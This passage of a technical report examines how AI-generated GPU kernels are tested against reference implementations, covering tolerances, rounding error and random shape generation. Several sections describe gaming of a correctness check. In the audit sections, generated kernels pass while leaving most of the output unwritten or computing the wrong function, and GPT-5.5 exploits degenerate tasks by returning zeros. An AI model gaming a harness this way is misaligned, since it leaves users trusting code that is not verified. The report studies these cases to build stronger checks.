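# Testing AI-optimised code against a reference implementation: random, held-out and adversarial inputs, and what passing them guarantees

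## Optimised code, its reference and the test that compares them

Optimising a program means rewriting it to do the same job in less time. The original is usually a version written for clarity that people have come to trust by reading and using it. This slow, trusted version is the reference implementation, and its outputs define the right answer. A faster version proposed as a replacement is a candidate. It should replace the reference only if there is some reason to think the two agree. That reason usually comes from a test that runs both on the same inputs and compares the outputs.

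Machine learning has many such pairs. A researcher with an idea for a new neural network writes it in PyTorch, a Python library in which one short line can multiply two huge matrices. The code is easy to read but often slow. Making it run fast on a GPU, the massively parallel processor on which most neural networks run, can take years. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. FlashAttention, a fast GPU implementation of the Transformer's central operation, came five years after the design, and adapting it to Nvidia's Hopper GPUs took two years from their release.

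Language models can now do this rewriting, usually in a loop. A searcher (the model plus whatever code drives it) proposes a candidate. A program called the harness compiles the candidate, runs it and the reference on the same test inputs, and measures the candidate's speed if the outputs agree. The harness returns the results to the searcher, which proposes another candidate. At the end, the loop keeps the fastest candidate that passed.

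KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch programs for language models to speed up, has a harness of this kind. In one experiment, Ouyang and colleagues gave each model ten turns per task. After every turn the model received its previous code, any compiler errors, the correctness result, the running time (a mean over 100 runs) and a profile of where the time was spent. On tasks that chain a few operations together, DeepSeek-R1 produced a correct kernel faster than PyTorch's in 36% of cases with a single attempt and in 72% with ten turns of feedback. In another experiment, they drew up to 100 independent attempts per task and counted the task as solved if any attempt was both correct and fast. These scores are now out of date. Martínez and Sorensen (2026) report in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* that by early 2026 a variety of approaches could pass most of the benchmark's single-operation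 tasks, and attention had moved to speed. The loop has stayed the same, and its correctness check both steers the search and provides the evidence on which people accept the winning kernel.

### Differential testing

Differential testing means running two implementations on the same inputs and treating any disagreement as a possible fault. The name comes from *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998), which describes testing compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions. A computer can generate millions of programs to test it with, but testers also need to know what each program should print. They call a source of correct answers an oracle, and a randomly generated program has none unless someone works through it by hand. McKeeman therefore gave the same program to several compilers, and if one of them led to a different result,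 a person had a reason to investigate.

Random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, so McKeeman's team generated test programs at seven levels of quality, from these up to valid programs that resembled real ones. They found a compiler that treated the condition "if (1.1)" as false and another that crashed on the constant 1E1000. Some disagreements between compilers were not bugs, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler and two correct programs can round a decimal number differently. The team handled rounding by printing only a few significant digits, a crude form of what kernel testers now call a tolerance, which is the largest difference that still counts as agreement.

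McKeeman also described differential testing for a company that is replacing an old compiler. Customers expect the new compiler to behave the same way, and the testing flags every new result that departs from the old, "correct or not". Optimised code is tested against its reference implementation in the same way, with the reference's output taken as the expected result instead of a vote among implementations.

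The method's best-known success came later and did rely on votes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) described Csmith, their generator of random C programs, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their harness compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared checksums of the variables' final values. With three or more compilers, one whose result differed from the majority was suspected of having a bug. Most of the work went into ensuring that each program had only one legitimate meaning, since the C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, any of which could make two correct compilers produce different results. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. One version of GCC, a widely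 used compiler, got a comparison between 1 and 255 wrong at every optimisation setting.

These compilers had all been through their makers' own test suites. Yang and colleagues concluded that fixed suites are inadequate for quality control, and they attributed Csmith's success in finding bugs partly to odd combinations of language features that such suites seldom contain. So differential testing is good at finding faults. A disagreement gives the tester a counterexample, an input on which the two programs differ, and one counterexample proves that the programs are not equivalent. Agreement is harder to interpret. This was less of a problem with GCC, because nobody had written it with Csmith's programs in view, whereas a searcher gets its results from the same harness that will be used to judge it.

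### Search before language models

Programs that search for faster code and use tests to filter the results are much older than language models. Massalin described one in *Superoptimizer* in 1987. It took a short piece of machine code and tried every possible sequence of instructions, from shortest to longest, until it found one that computed the same function. Its first version compared programs exactly, by reducing each to an expression in Boolean logic. That allowed about 40 comparisons a second and limited the search to programs of three instructions. Massalin then added a quick test before this comparison, which ran each new program on a few inputs and rejected it at the first wrong output. This raised the rate to 50,000 a second and extended the search to programs of a dozen instructions.

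One result was a version of the signum function, which returns −1, 0 or 1 according to the sign of its input. The ordinary compiler needed nine instructions for it, while the search found a version with four and no conditional jumps. Massalin picked the test inputs by hand. The first three were −1000, 0 and 456, which together eliminate any program that always gives the same answer or returns its input. The tests then covered every whole number from −1024 to 1024, which is 2,049 of the roughly 4.3 billion values a 32-bit register can hold.

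Massalin planned to run the exact comparison on the few programs that passed the small test. Those programs almost never failed the exact comparison, and for most interesting functions the Boolean expressions were too big to fit in memory, so Massalin dropped it and read the programs instead, finding none that were incorrect. This is evidence that a small test can be enough, but the programs were at most 13 instructions long, someone who understood the function had chosen the inputs, and a person still read each program before using it.

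*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, a system that optimises x86 programs and checks them against a reference with both tests and a proof. STOKE makes random changes to a program and scores each version on correctness and estimated speed. To score correctness, it runs the version on a set of test cases, 32 by default, and counts the bits in which the outputs differ from the reference's. Only when that count reaches zero does a theorem prover try to show that the two programs agree on all inputs. The tests come first because STOKE could run almost 500,000 test cases a second but fewer than 100 proofs. If a proof fails, the prover supplies a counterexample, which STOKE adds to the test cases so that they catch the same mistake in later versions. Schkufza and colleagues report that after few such failures, the tests predicted the prover's answer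 well.

STOKE took a multiplication routine from the cryptography library OpenSSL, found a different algorithm that ran 1.6 times as fast as GCC's best code, and proved the result equivalent to the original. It cannot handle loops, and its prover assumes only that 64-bit multiplication gives equal outputs for equal inputs. Both of these systems used tests to filter candidates, but accepting one also required a proof or a careful reading. Martínez and Sorensen note that, apart from a few recent projects that use formal proof, generated GPU kernels are still judged correct if they pass a test suite.

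### GPU kernels

A kernel is a function that runs on a GPU across many threads, or single lines of execution, at once. The CPU launches a kernel as a grid of blocks, each with the same number of threads (up to 1,024 in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system). Each thread computes its position in the grid, which determines the part of the data it handles. Threads in the same block can exchange values through a small, fast shared memory and wait for each other at a barrier. Much of the skill in writing fast kernels is in using that memory well. For instance, a programmer may fuse several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results don't have to be written to the GPU's large, slow memory and read back.

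The data are arrays, each with a shape, such as 4096 rows by 1024 columns, and a data type, such as 32-bit floating point. Shape matters because threads come in blocks of fixed size, and an array's size may not be a multiple of the block size. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's announcement of its benchmark, *KernelBench*, contains a simple kernel for adding two vectors of 128 numbers. The kernel uses blocks of 256 threads, so half of the threads in its single block have nothing to add, and a one-line check stops them from writing past the end of the array.

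It is easy to divide work among threads in a way that fails only for some matrix shapes. Martínez and Sorensen give a textbook matrix multiplication that assigns one thread to each cell of the output and launches one block for every 1,024 cells, with the number of blocks rounded down. For a 4096 by 4096 output, the division is exact. For a 1000 by 1000 output, it gives 976 blocks, which cover 999,424 cells, so the last 576 never receive a value. The code is correct as long as the number of cells is a multiple of 1,024, but that condition appears nowhere in it.

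### KernelBench's original test

Each KernelBench task includes a PyTorch reference and a short function that generates random inputs of one fixed shape. In the original test, described by Ouyang and colleagues, the harness draws five inputs, which differ only in their values, and runs the reference and the candidate on each. It accepts the candidate if the outputs match within a tolerance all five times. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab deliberately did not require kernels to work at other shapes, because it wanted a low-effort way to produce specialised ones.

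The paper gives five draws, but Martínez and Sorensen found one for the softmax task in the version they audited. The number is adjustable, so the two figures need not conflict.

To check whether five random inputs were enough, Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels with five inputs and with a hundred. Fifty kernels passed every time in both tests. Nineteen gave wrong values every time, and the other 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned an array of the wrong shape. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others, so the extra 95 inputs changed no verdicts. This is a fair argument for stopping at five inputs drawn this way, but it doesn't apply to faults that depend on the input's shape, because all hundred inputs for a task had the same shape.

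The paper also defends random testing by pointing out that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. For a kernel at one fixed shape, however, the obstacle is the number of possible inputs. Two vectors of 128 numbers, at 32 bits each, can take 2<sup>8192</sup> different combinations of values, which is too many for any harness to test.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* later enlarged many of the benchmark's arrays, mainly to make the timings meaningful, and added an option to draw values from several probability distributions. But according to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026), KernelBench and two similar benchmarks, TritonBench and GEAK, still check each kernel on a small sample of inputs, with the shape, data type and tolerance all fixed.

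### A softmax kernel with one wrong constant

Softmax is a function that turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1:

$$y_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Triton is a language for writing kernels that operate on a whole block of array positions at a time (in CUDA, a "block" is instead a group of threads). In Triton's *Fused Softmax* tutorial, the block length is the smallest power of two that can hold a row. A row of three values sits in a block of four, and the kernel fills the leftover position with minus infinity. Since *e* raised to minus infinity is 0, that position adds nothing to the sum. The kernel also subtracts the row's largest value from every entry before taking exponentials. This keeps the numbers small, and its effect cancels out in the final fractions.

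A candidate might fill the leftover positions with 0 instead. This is an easy mistake, because 0 is the right filler in a kernel that only sums a row, but in softmax each filler 0 wrongly adds *e*<sup>0</sup> = 1 to the sum. For a row of three zeros, the reference adds three exponentials of 1 and returns 1/3 for every entry, while the candidate adds a fourth 1 and returns 1/4. A row of four zeros has no leftover position, so the candidate correctly returns 1/4.

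For a row of length *n* in a block of length *B*, the faulty kernel computes

$$\tilde{y}_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{(B-n) + \sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

When the row fills the block, there is no extra term and the kernel is correct for any values. When the row is shorter than the block, every output is too small by an amount that depends on the values. For a row of three 10s, each output is too small by only about 0.000005, because the extra term adds just 1 to a sum of about 66,000.

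If the one shape in a KernelBench task has rows of 1,024 entries, this kernel passes all five draws and would also pass five million. With rows of three entries, the first draw would almost certainly make it fail. Whether the same kernel passes therefore depends on the row length that the task writer chose in advance.

Test results are even harder to interpret when the code comes from a search. The search may try hundreds of candidates for a single task, and the harness rejects those that disagree with the reference on the inputs it draws. Correct kernels pass, but so do faulty ones whose errors occur only on other inputs. The winning candidate will therefore have a clean test record whether or not it is correct on the inputs that nobody ran.

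## What counts as agreeing with the reference

A harness needs a rule for deciding whether a candidate's output agrees with the reference's. For most GPU kernels, requiring identical outputs would reject almost every correct candidate, because adding the same floating-point numbers in a different order can give a different total.

### Why correct kernels give different totals

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets where the point goes. After each operation, the hardware rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. Suppose a machine keeps three decimal digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the small numbers first, 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which rounds to 101. The true sum is 100.8, so the first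 total is off by 0.8 and the second by 0.2.

The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, and behaves the same way. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, but adding 2 once gives 16,777,218. The two common 16-bit formats are much coarser, because fp16 keeps 11 binary digits and bf16 keeps only 8.

When large terms cancel, the error can be as big as the answer. On the three-digit machine, (100 + 0.4) − 100 is 0, but (100 − 100) + 0.4 is 0.4.

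Optimising a kernel usually changes the order of its additions. A simple program adds up a row from one end to the other, while a fast kernel gives each thread a piece of the row and then combines the partial sums. Neither order is the official one, so the harness has to allow for the resulting difference in output.

### The usual rule

PyTorch's `allclose` function compares two arrays element by element. If *x* is the candidate's value at some position and *y* is the reference's, the two agree when

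$$|x-y| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol}\,|y|$$

and the arrays agree when this holds at every position. The relative tolerance, rtol, gives an allowance in proportion to the reference's value. At 0.0001 it allows a difference of 0.1 on an output of 1,000 and 0.001 on an output of 10. This suits rounding error, which usually grows with the numbers involved. But it allows nothing when *y* is 0, where a correct kernel may well return a tiny number left over from cancellation. The absolute tolerance, atol, therefore adds a fixed amount everywhere. If the two tolerances are equal, atol matters more for outputs smaller than 1 and rtol for larger ones.

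KernelBench sets both to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones, according to its code as quoted in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026). Programmers usually pick such values by hand and tend to raise them over time. In *Beyond atol and rtol*, Shi (2026) searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimated that about 2.5 changes loosened a tolerance for every one that tightened it. One test in Liger, a library of kernels for training language models, has an atol of 10,000. A test in vLLM, a language-model server, set both tolerances to 0.5 and checked only a small part of the output while a wrong memory offset was corrupting the results.

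### Wrong outputs within the tolerance

Martínez and Sorensen audited KernelBench's test in 2026, partly by putting faults into simple kernels they had checked by hand. The test was especially weak on the softmax task, whose input has 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers. The outputs in each row add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000025, while atol is 0.0001, roughly 40 times as much. The harness accepted a kernel that skipped half the output positions, another that stored every value one place too far to the right, and a third that lacked a barrier its threads needed. On a smaller matrix, where the correct outputs are larger, the first two were off by more than 0.0006.

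An array of zeros passes too, and Martínez and Sorensen give a short proof. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, so each exponential lies between 1 and *e*, and the sum over a row is at least 393,216. No output can therefore be larger than

$$\frac{e}{393{,}216} \approx 0.0000069$$

If the candidate returns 0, its error equals the correct output, which is at most a fourteenth of atol, so it passes. Returning 0 also passes for any row longer than about 27,000 entries. Any array of numbers between 0 and 0.0001 passes this test.

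The tolerance also hides the fault in the softmax kernel with the wrong filler value, even though the task's input shape triggers it. Rows of 393,216 entries sit in blocks of 524,288, so the kernel adds 131,072 extra ones to each sum and returns outputs about 16% too small.

Language models have produced such kernels without anyone planting a fault. Agarwal and colleagues tested generated kernels on 60 KernelBench tasks in bf16, with the tolerance of 0.01, and later found two wrong softmax kernels among their successes. One, scored at 1.741 times PyTorch's speed, was the team's best result for two days. It applied softmax to chunks of 1,024 entries instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1, but the individual outputs were still only around 0.001, below the tolerance. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output array and scored 283 times PyTorch's speed. The team investigated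 it only because moving the data for a softmax takes longer than that on their hardware.

Four of the 60 tasks accept all zeros at this tolerance, and two of them still do at 0.0001. Agarwal and colleagues propose three checks that do not depend on the scale of the outputs:

- The overall error must be small relative to the reference. They take the square root of the sum of squared errors, divide it by the same quantity for the reference's output, and require less than 0.02. The largest single error must also be under 5% of the largest output.
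- The candidate must have written about as much of its output array as the reference did, judged by the share of non-zero entries.
- Where the operation has a known property, the output must have it. For example, the rows of a softmax must add up to 1.

The first and third checks catch both kernels. The second catches only the kernel that left most of its output unwritten, because the other filled the whole array. An array of zeros fails the first check with an overall error of exactly 1, fifty times the limit. The first check is weaker on arrays that mix large and small values, since entries below 5% of the largest can be entirely wrong and still pass if they contribute little to the overall sum.

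Checking the size of the reference's output before running any candidate also helps. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much error a tolerance of 0.01 leaves undetected in softmax. An output can be off by 39% of its value when a row has 64 entries, and by 2,500 times its value when a row has 393,216. They also inserted faults into kernels for softmax and log-softmax, which have almost the same structure. At that tolerance, 28 faults went undetected in softmax and 9 in log-softmax, whose outputs are around 10 in magnitude. Agarwal and colleagues nearly repeated KernelBench's mistake in their own benchmark, where one task's largest output was 0.0125, just above the tolerance, until they rescaled its data.

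### Correct kernels outside the tolerance

The same audit found KernelBench rejecting correct kernels. Martínez and Sorensen used a textbook matrix multiplication for the benchmark's matrix-vector task, treating the vector as a matrix one column wide. The harness rejected it, reporting a maximum difference of 53.5.

Each output in this task is the sum of about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) products. The textbook kernel adds them one at a time to a running total, while PyTorch's routine adds them in some other order. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, as in the softmax task, the products average 1/4 and the total is about 262,000, so the rule allows a difference of about 26. (Rounding could hardly cause an error of 53.5 in outputs of order one, which is how Martínez and Sorensen describe them.) Once the running total passes 131,072, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1/64 apart. From then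 on, adding a product smaller than 1/128 leaves the total unchanged, and larger products are rounded to a multiple of 1/64. These errors build up over the remaining half a million or so additions.

Martínez and Sorensen then switched the kernel to Kahan summation, which tracks the rounding error in each addition and corrects for it in the next. The difference fell to about 0.03. Kahan summation is very accurate, so PyTorch's result must have been close to the true one, and the textbook kernel was off by about 2 parts in 10,000. The textbook kernel computes the right function, but less accurately than the reference. Whether the harness was wrong to reject it depends on how much accuracy the user needs, which nobody had specified.

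Five generated Triton kernels for matrix multiplication failed for a different reason. By default, Triton's multiplication routine shortens 32-bit inputs to the TF32 format, which has 10 binary digits after the leading 1 instead of 23, because the GPU can multiply TF32 numbers much faster. All five kernels failed at a tolerance of 0.0001 and passed at 0.001. They also passed at 0.0001 after a single change, which was to switch on full precision.

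A looser tolerance would accept these kernels, which is why *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.001. The paper reports scores for seven models at both 0.001 and the stricter 0.0001. On single-operation tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 99% at the looser setting and 83% at the stricter one, and Kimi K2.6 solved 96% and 72%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the stricter setting rejecting correct kernels that add up long rows. They base this on an estimate of rounding error, so some of the rejected kernels may have been faulty. The stricter setting also raised GPT-5.5's average speed from 0.90 to 1.25 times PyTorch's, because the kernels it removed were mostly slow. The looser setting, however, makes the softmax task ten times easier to pass with wrong outputs.

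### What better tolerances cost

Adjusting a single tolerance means trading wrongly rejected kernels against wrongly accepted ones, because a correct kernel's rounding error depends on its input. Shi measured this for part of RMSNorm, which divides each row by its root mean square. Correct versions needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on normally distributed inputs and 0.125 on rows close to zero, where the division magnifies rounding errors. Du and colleagues made a correct kernel fail by multiplying the inputs to a sum of 4,096 mixed-sign terms by 300. The rounding error grew with the terms, but the terms largely cancelled, so the total stayed small and rtol added little to the allowed error. Tests using their reconstruction of a published recipe for random inputs rejected correct kernels 107 times.

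A 16-bit reference can be less accurate than the candidate, so a test can reject correct code. Computing the reference in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps 53 binary digits, makes its rounding error negligible. In one case from Shi, a Liger kernel returned 0.001465, which matched the 64-bit result to four significant digits, while PyTorch's bf16 version returned 0.001816, an error of 24%. PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of the runs of correct Liger kernels, often because the reference was less accurate. Sarkar used a 64-bit reference, with absolute tolerances set for each operation and data type, and rejected none of the 15 correct kernels.

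A 64-bit reference still needs a tolerance. Shi set tolerances as a developer might before releasing a test, by running correct kernels on normally distributed inputs of one shape and choosing the smallest tolerances that let them pass. On a wider range of inputs, these tolerances rejected 19.9% of correct Liger runs with PyTorch as the reference and 18.0% with the 64-bit reference.

Another remedy is to calibrate tolerances from the errors observed in correct kernels. For each operation and data type, Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, recorded the largest error in each passing run of a correct kernel and set the absolute tolerance to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors. For attention in fp16, the calibrated tolerance was 2,184 times as tight as the hand-picked one. Across seven faulty kernels, the share of test cases that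 exposed the fault rose from 73.2% to 82.4%. False alarms rose from none to 20 in 1,882 runs of correct kernels, or 1.1%.

That estimate is probably too low for new inputs, because Sarkar used the same runs to set the tolerances and count the false alarms. Shi applied the same rule to later runs of correct kernels, using PyTorch as the reference, and it rejected between 31% and 41% of them, depending on the library. On rows close to zero, it rejected at least 90%. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem if a candidate has to pass every test. If the false alarms were independent, a correct candidate would have a 63% chance of failing at least one of 100 tests. Calibration also requires a kernel that the tester already knows is correct.

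*MKEvolve* (2026) calibrates the tolerance for each stage of a computation separately. It runs each correct stage 20 times and sets the tolerance at the largest error plus three standard deviations. Checking stage by stage helps because a later operation can shrink an error made by an earlier one. But it works only if the candidate exposes its intermediate results, and many fast kernels get their speed by never writing those to memory.

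The remaining approach is to calculate how much rounding error a correct kernel could make on the given input. Suppose the kernel sums *n* terms, and let *u* be the largest relative error of one rounding, which is 2<sup>−24</sup> in 32-bit arithmetic. If every rounding erred in the same direction, the total error could reach about *nu* times the sum of the terms' sizes. If the errors behave like independent random numbers with an average of zero, they mostly cancel, and the likely error is closer to √*n* · *u* times that sum. The matrix-vector product has a million terms and a total of 262,000, so its worst-case error is about 16,000 and its likely error about 16. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) allow four times the likely error in one of their verifier's twelve checks. With the total as the scale, the allowance would be at least 64 here,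 so the textbook kernel would pass.

Shi's tool, numoracle, extends this kind of calculation to whole kernels. The tester writes the reference as a short program that also states where a correct kernel rounds and to which format. The tool runs it in 64-bit arithmetic on the actual test input, carrying an error bound along with every value, and ends up with a separate allowance for each output. Shi tried it on 13 kernels from three libraries. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels and harmless variants on each of two GPUs. The results for Liger, with 53 faults that Shi inserted, show the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults:

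| Rule | Correct runs rejected | Faults caught, of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's default tolerances | 24.0% | 40 |
| 0.01 for both terms | 0.2% | 26 |
| Tuned in advance, PyTorch reference | 19.9% | 53 |
| Tuned in advance, 64-bit reference | 18.0% | 44 |
| Derived by numoracle | 0% | 50 |

Shi also tried 400 ways of tuning ordinary tolerances. Those that kept false alarms to 1% or less on every group of Liger inputs caught at most 31 of the 53 faults.

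These are a developer's tests of their own tool, and the method has drawbacks. The check took a median of 83 times as long as the kernel itself, although that was under 14 milliseconds on the faster GPU. On more extreme inputs, numoracle's result was inconclusive in 3.7% of runs. The tester also has to describe the rounding correctly. An early description of one kernel specified 32-bit precision where the kernel used bf16, which caused false alarms until an audit corrected it. The bounds are also valid only if rounding errors average out to zero, which they don't for some inputs, such as arrays filled with a single value. Shi offers a worst-case mode without this assumption, but its bounds are 2.2 to 4.4 times as wide for some kernels. Some faults are too small for any usable tolerance to reveal, and a later section covers those.

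### Where exact comparison works

Integer code avoids the problem because integer addition on a GPU gives the same total in any order, even if the total overflows and wraps around. A harness can require identical bits without false alarms from rounding, as Massalin's superoptimiser and STOKE did for machine code. False alarms can still occur if the task allows more than one right answer. For example, a sorting routine may be free to return tied items in either order, and in C the result of overflowing a signed integer is undefined.

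Exact comparison also works for floating-point kernels that copy or select values without adding them. Martínez and Sorensen proved exact equality for their own kernels on 14 of KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks, including ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with 0) and finding the largest value in a row. Agarwal and colleagues tested a kernel that combined eight table lookups. It matched the reference bit for bit and ran 6.9 times as fast as their baseline.

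Even a kernel that adds numbers can be compared exactly with the reference on suitable inputs. If every input is a small whole number and no partial sum exceeds 16,777,216, 32-bit floating-point addition makes no rounding errors, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Such inputs can expose a skipped or misplaced element, but they don't test the kernel's accuracy on ordinary data.

### When the reference is at fault

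All of these rules treat the reference's output as the right answer. In some KernelBench tasks, that answer is the same for every input. Zhang and colleagues found three whose correct output is always zero. One of them replaces every positive number with 0 and then every negative number with 0. GPT-5.5 exploited this in all three tasks by writing kernels that return zeros, for speedups of 34 to 235 times. These kernels are correct on every input, so no test could reject them, and the only remedy is to drop the tasks. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, had already removed 45 of the 250 tasks. In some, the output didn't depend on the input, as with the mean of a softmax. In others, the outputs were so small that rounding error would dominate them.

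A reference can also be inaccurate. Du and colleagues found two KernelBench tasks, both whole neural networks, where the reference's output differs from that of the same program in 64-bit arithmetic by more than the benchmark's tolerance. A perfectly accurate candidate would fail these tasks.

Sometimes people want code to reproduce the reference's rounding errors as well. Liger's developers changed one of their kernels so that it rounds an intermediate value in the same place as the version from Hugging Face, a widely used library of models. According to Shi, the old kernel was more accurate, so it was faulty only if the goal was to match the reference's exact behaviour rather than the mathematical formula it implements. Numoracle has a separate mode for each goal, but its mode for matching a reference's behaviour was too loose to detect this change.

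The reference may give different outputs on two runs with the same input, because some GPU kernels add partial sums in whatever order the threads finish. Running the reference several times shows how large this variation is, and the tolerance has to be at least that wide. Shah and Shrestha require a candidate to return identical bytes on five runs. This catches unstable kernels without any tolerance, but it also rejects correct ones whose threads add in varying order. Random weights can cause much larger differences. Agarwal and colleagues once saw apparent errors of 140% in three correct kernels because their harness had given the reference and the candidate different weights.

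Special values need their own rule. Floating-point formats include infinity, for results too large to store, and NaN ("not a number"), for results such as 0/0. NaN isn't equal to anything, including itself, so by default `allclose` reports a disagreement even when both programs return NaN. Zhang and colleagues dropped the 2 in 1,000 test settings in which the reference returned NaN or infinity or stopped with an error.

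Shah and Shrestha put NaN and infinity into the inputs of 2,638 generated kernels that another system had accepted. Of these, 868 failed to reproduce the reference's pattern of special values, typically because they returned an ordinary number instead. For example, a kernel that implements ReLU with CUDA's standard maximum function returns 0 when the input is NaN, whereas PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN. Shah and Shrestha count this as a fault, since the kernel is meant to replace a particular PyTorch module and losing a NaN can hide a failure during training. Zhang and colleagues call such differences arguable. The reference's code shows how it treats NaN but not whether anyone relies on that, so the person who sets the task has to say whether candidates must do the same.

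## Random inputs: which shapes, data types and values to draw

A tolerance check can catch a fault only if some test input makes the candidate's output wrong. KernelBench's harness varies only the values of its inputs, so it can miss faults that other kinds of input would expose.

### What can vary

Test inputs can differ in their values, shape, data type or memory layout. The configuration consists of the shape, data type and memory layout, along with settings such as the axis along which a sum runs.

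The input values must be ones for which a fault would change the output by more than the test's tolerance. One KernelBench task subtracts 2 from each number and applies ReLU. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the correct output is 0 everywhere, so code that always returns 0 would pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists this task among those whose outputs are insensitive to the benchmark's random inputs. The choice of values also matters for RMSNorm, which divides each row by the square root of its mean square. Suppose a candidate omits the square root. For inputs from the standard normal distribution, the mean square and its root are both close to 1, so in a typical row of 4,096 numbers the outputs are off by only about 1%. For inputs spread evenly between −10 and 10, the mean square is about 33 and its root about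 5.8, so the outputs are too small by a factor of about 5.8 and any sensible tolerance exposes the fault.

The data type determines the precision and range of the arithmetic. The largest finite fp16 number is 65,504, so a kernel that squares 300 in fp16 gets infinity, while in 32-bit arithmetic it gets 90,000.

Memory layout is the order in which the elements sit in memory. A matrix with rows 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 is normally stored as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. PyTorch usually transposes it by changing the step from one element to the next, without moving the elements. A kernel that reads the memory in order therefore reads the first row of the transpose as 1, 2 instead of 1, 4.

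Two of the earlier examples have faults that depend on the input's shape: the matrix multiplication that needs a multiple of 1,024 cells and the softmax with the wrong filler. *Racer* (2026) describes a similar fault in a published library, fla, whose squared-ReLU kernel writes past the end of its array when the length is not a multiple of the block size.

Drawing more values does nothing to expose a fault that appears only at other shapes. Suppose a fault exists at a share *p* of the shapes that users need, and at those shapes a random draw of values exposes it with probability *q*. If the task writer picks one of the shapes at random and the harness draws *n* sets of values for it, the chance of catching the fault is

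$$p\,\bigl(1-(1-q)^n\bigr)$$

which never exceeds *p*. If the harness picks a new shape for every draw, the chance is

$$1-(1-pq)^n$$

which approaches 1. With *p* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.9, a single shape gives a 25% chance after five draws and still 25% after a thousand. Changing the shape each time gives 72% after five draws and 99% after twenty.

### Drawing arrays that fit together

Shapes are harder to randomise than values because the shapes of the arrays in one input depend on each other. Matrix A can be multiplied by matrix B only if A has as many columns as B has rows, and NumPy, Python's standard array library, raises an error otherwise. If a harness draws each dimension separately from five candidate sizes, only one pair of matrices in five will fit on average, and the rest will test only the error handling.

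Schema-aware generation names the dimensions so that the input shapes are compatible. The schema for matrix multiplication is A[M,K] · B[K,N]. For each test, the harness picks one value each for M, K and N and builds both matrices from them, so the two uses of K always match. Attention, the central operation of the Transformer, takes three arrays, which Sarkar writes as q[M,D], k[N,D] and v[N,D]. If the harness drew each of their six dimensions separately from five sizes, the shapes would be compatible less than 1% of the time.

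The idea also applies outside GPU code. The Python testing library hypothesis-gufunc can generate valid pairs of matrices from the signature (m,n),(n,p)->(m,p) alone, according to its documentation, *Hypothesis GU Funcs*. The task definitions in *KernelShift* (2026), a kernel benchmark, also name every dimension and give a rule for any that depends on the others.

Inputs with matching shapes can still be invalid. For example, a table lookup needs row numbers that exist in the table. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* identifies false positives as an obstacle to testing GPU kernels in isolation, and runs whole programs instead, so that each kernel receives its data from the code that normally calls it. A harness for optimised kernels usually has only the kernel and its reference, so the schema has to state which inputs are valid.

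### Two experiments with planted faults

Sarkar measured the effect of input choice in two studies from June 2026. The first used 24 kernels, of which 15 were correct and nine contained the kind of fault that language models are known to make when copying a formula. The faults included leaving the square root out of RMSNorm, using the wrong filler value in softmax, and overwriting the running total in a matrix multiplication instead of adding to it. Some of the kernels were real Triton code and others were NumPy stand-ins.

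Each dimension had a list of ordinary and awkward candidate sizes, such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025. The harness drew 30 inputs for each kernel and data type and compared the outputs with a 64-bit reference. All nine faulty kernels failed and all 15 correct ones passed. Sarkar then added a correct and a faulty version of FlashAttention and repeated the test on five GPU models. Each kernel's result was the same on all five. A seed determines each draw, so a failure can be replayed exactly. The tool also searches for the smallest shape that still fails, which for one of the softmax kernels was a single row of three numbers.

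Sarkar reports that all nine faulty kernels pass a conventional test at one shape. Some of them pass only because the test's tolerance is unusually loose. For example, one kernel computes GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, without its factor of ½, so for an input of 1 it returns 1.68 instead of 0.84. That kernel would fail at any shape under KernelBench's tolerances.

The second study, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026), separates such faults from those that appear only on particular inputs. It tested seven strategies for drawing inputs on the enlarged set of 26 kernels, ten of them faulty. Each strategy made eight draws per kernel, for a total of 80 runs on faulty kernels and 128 on correct ones.

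| Inputs drawn | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Regular sizes: 128, 256, 512 | 64% | 0% |
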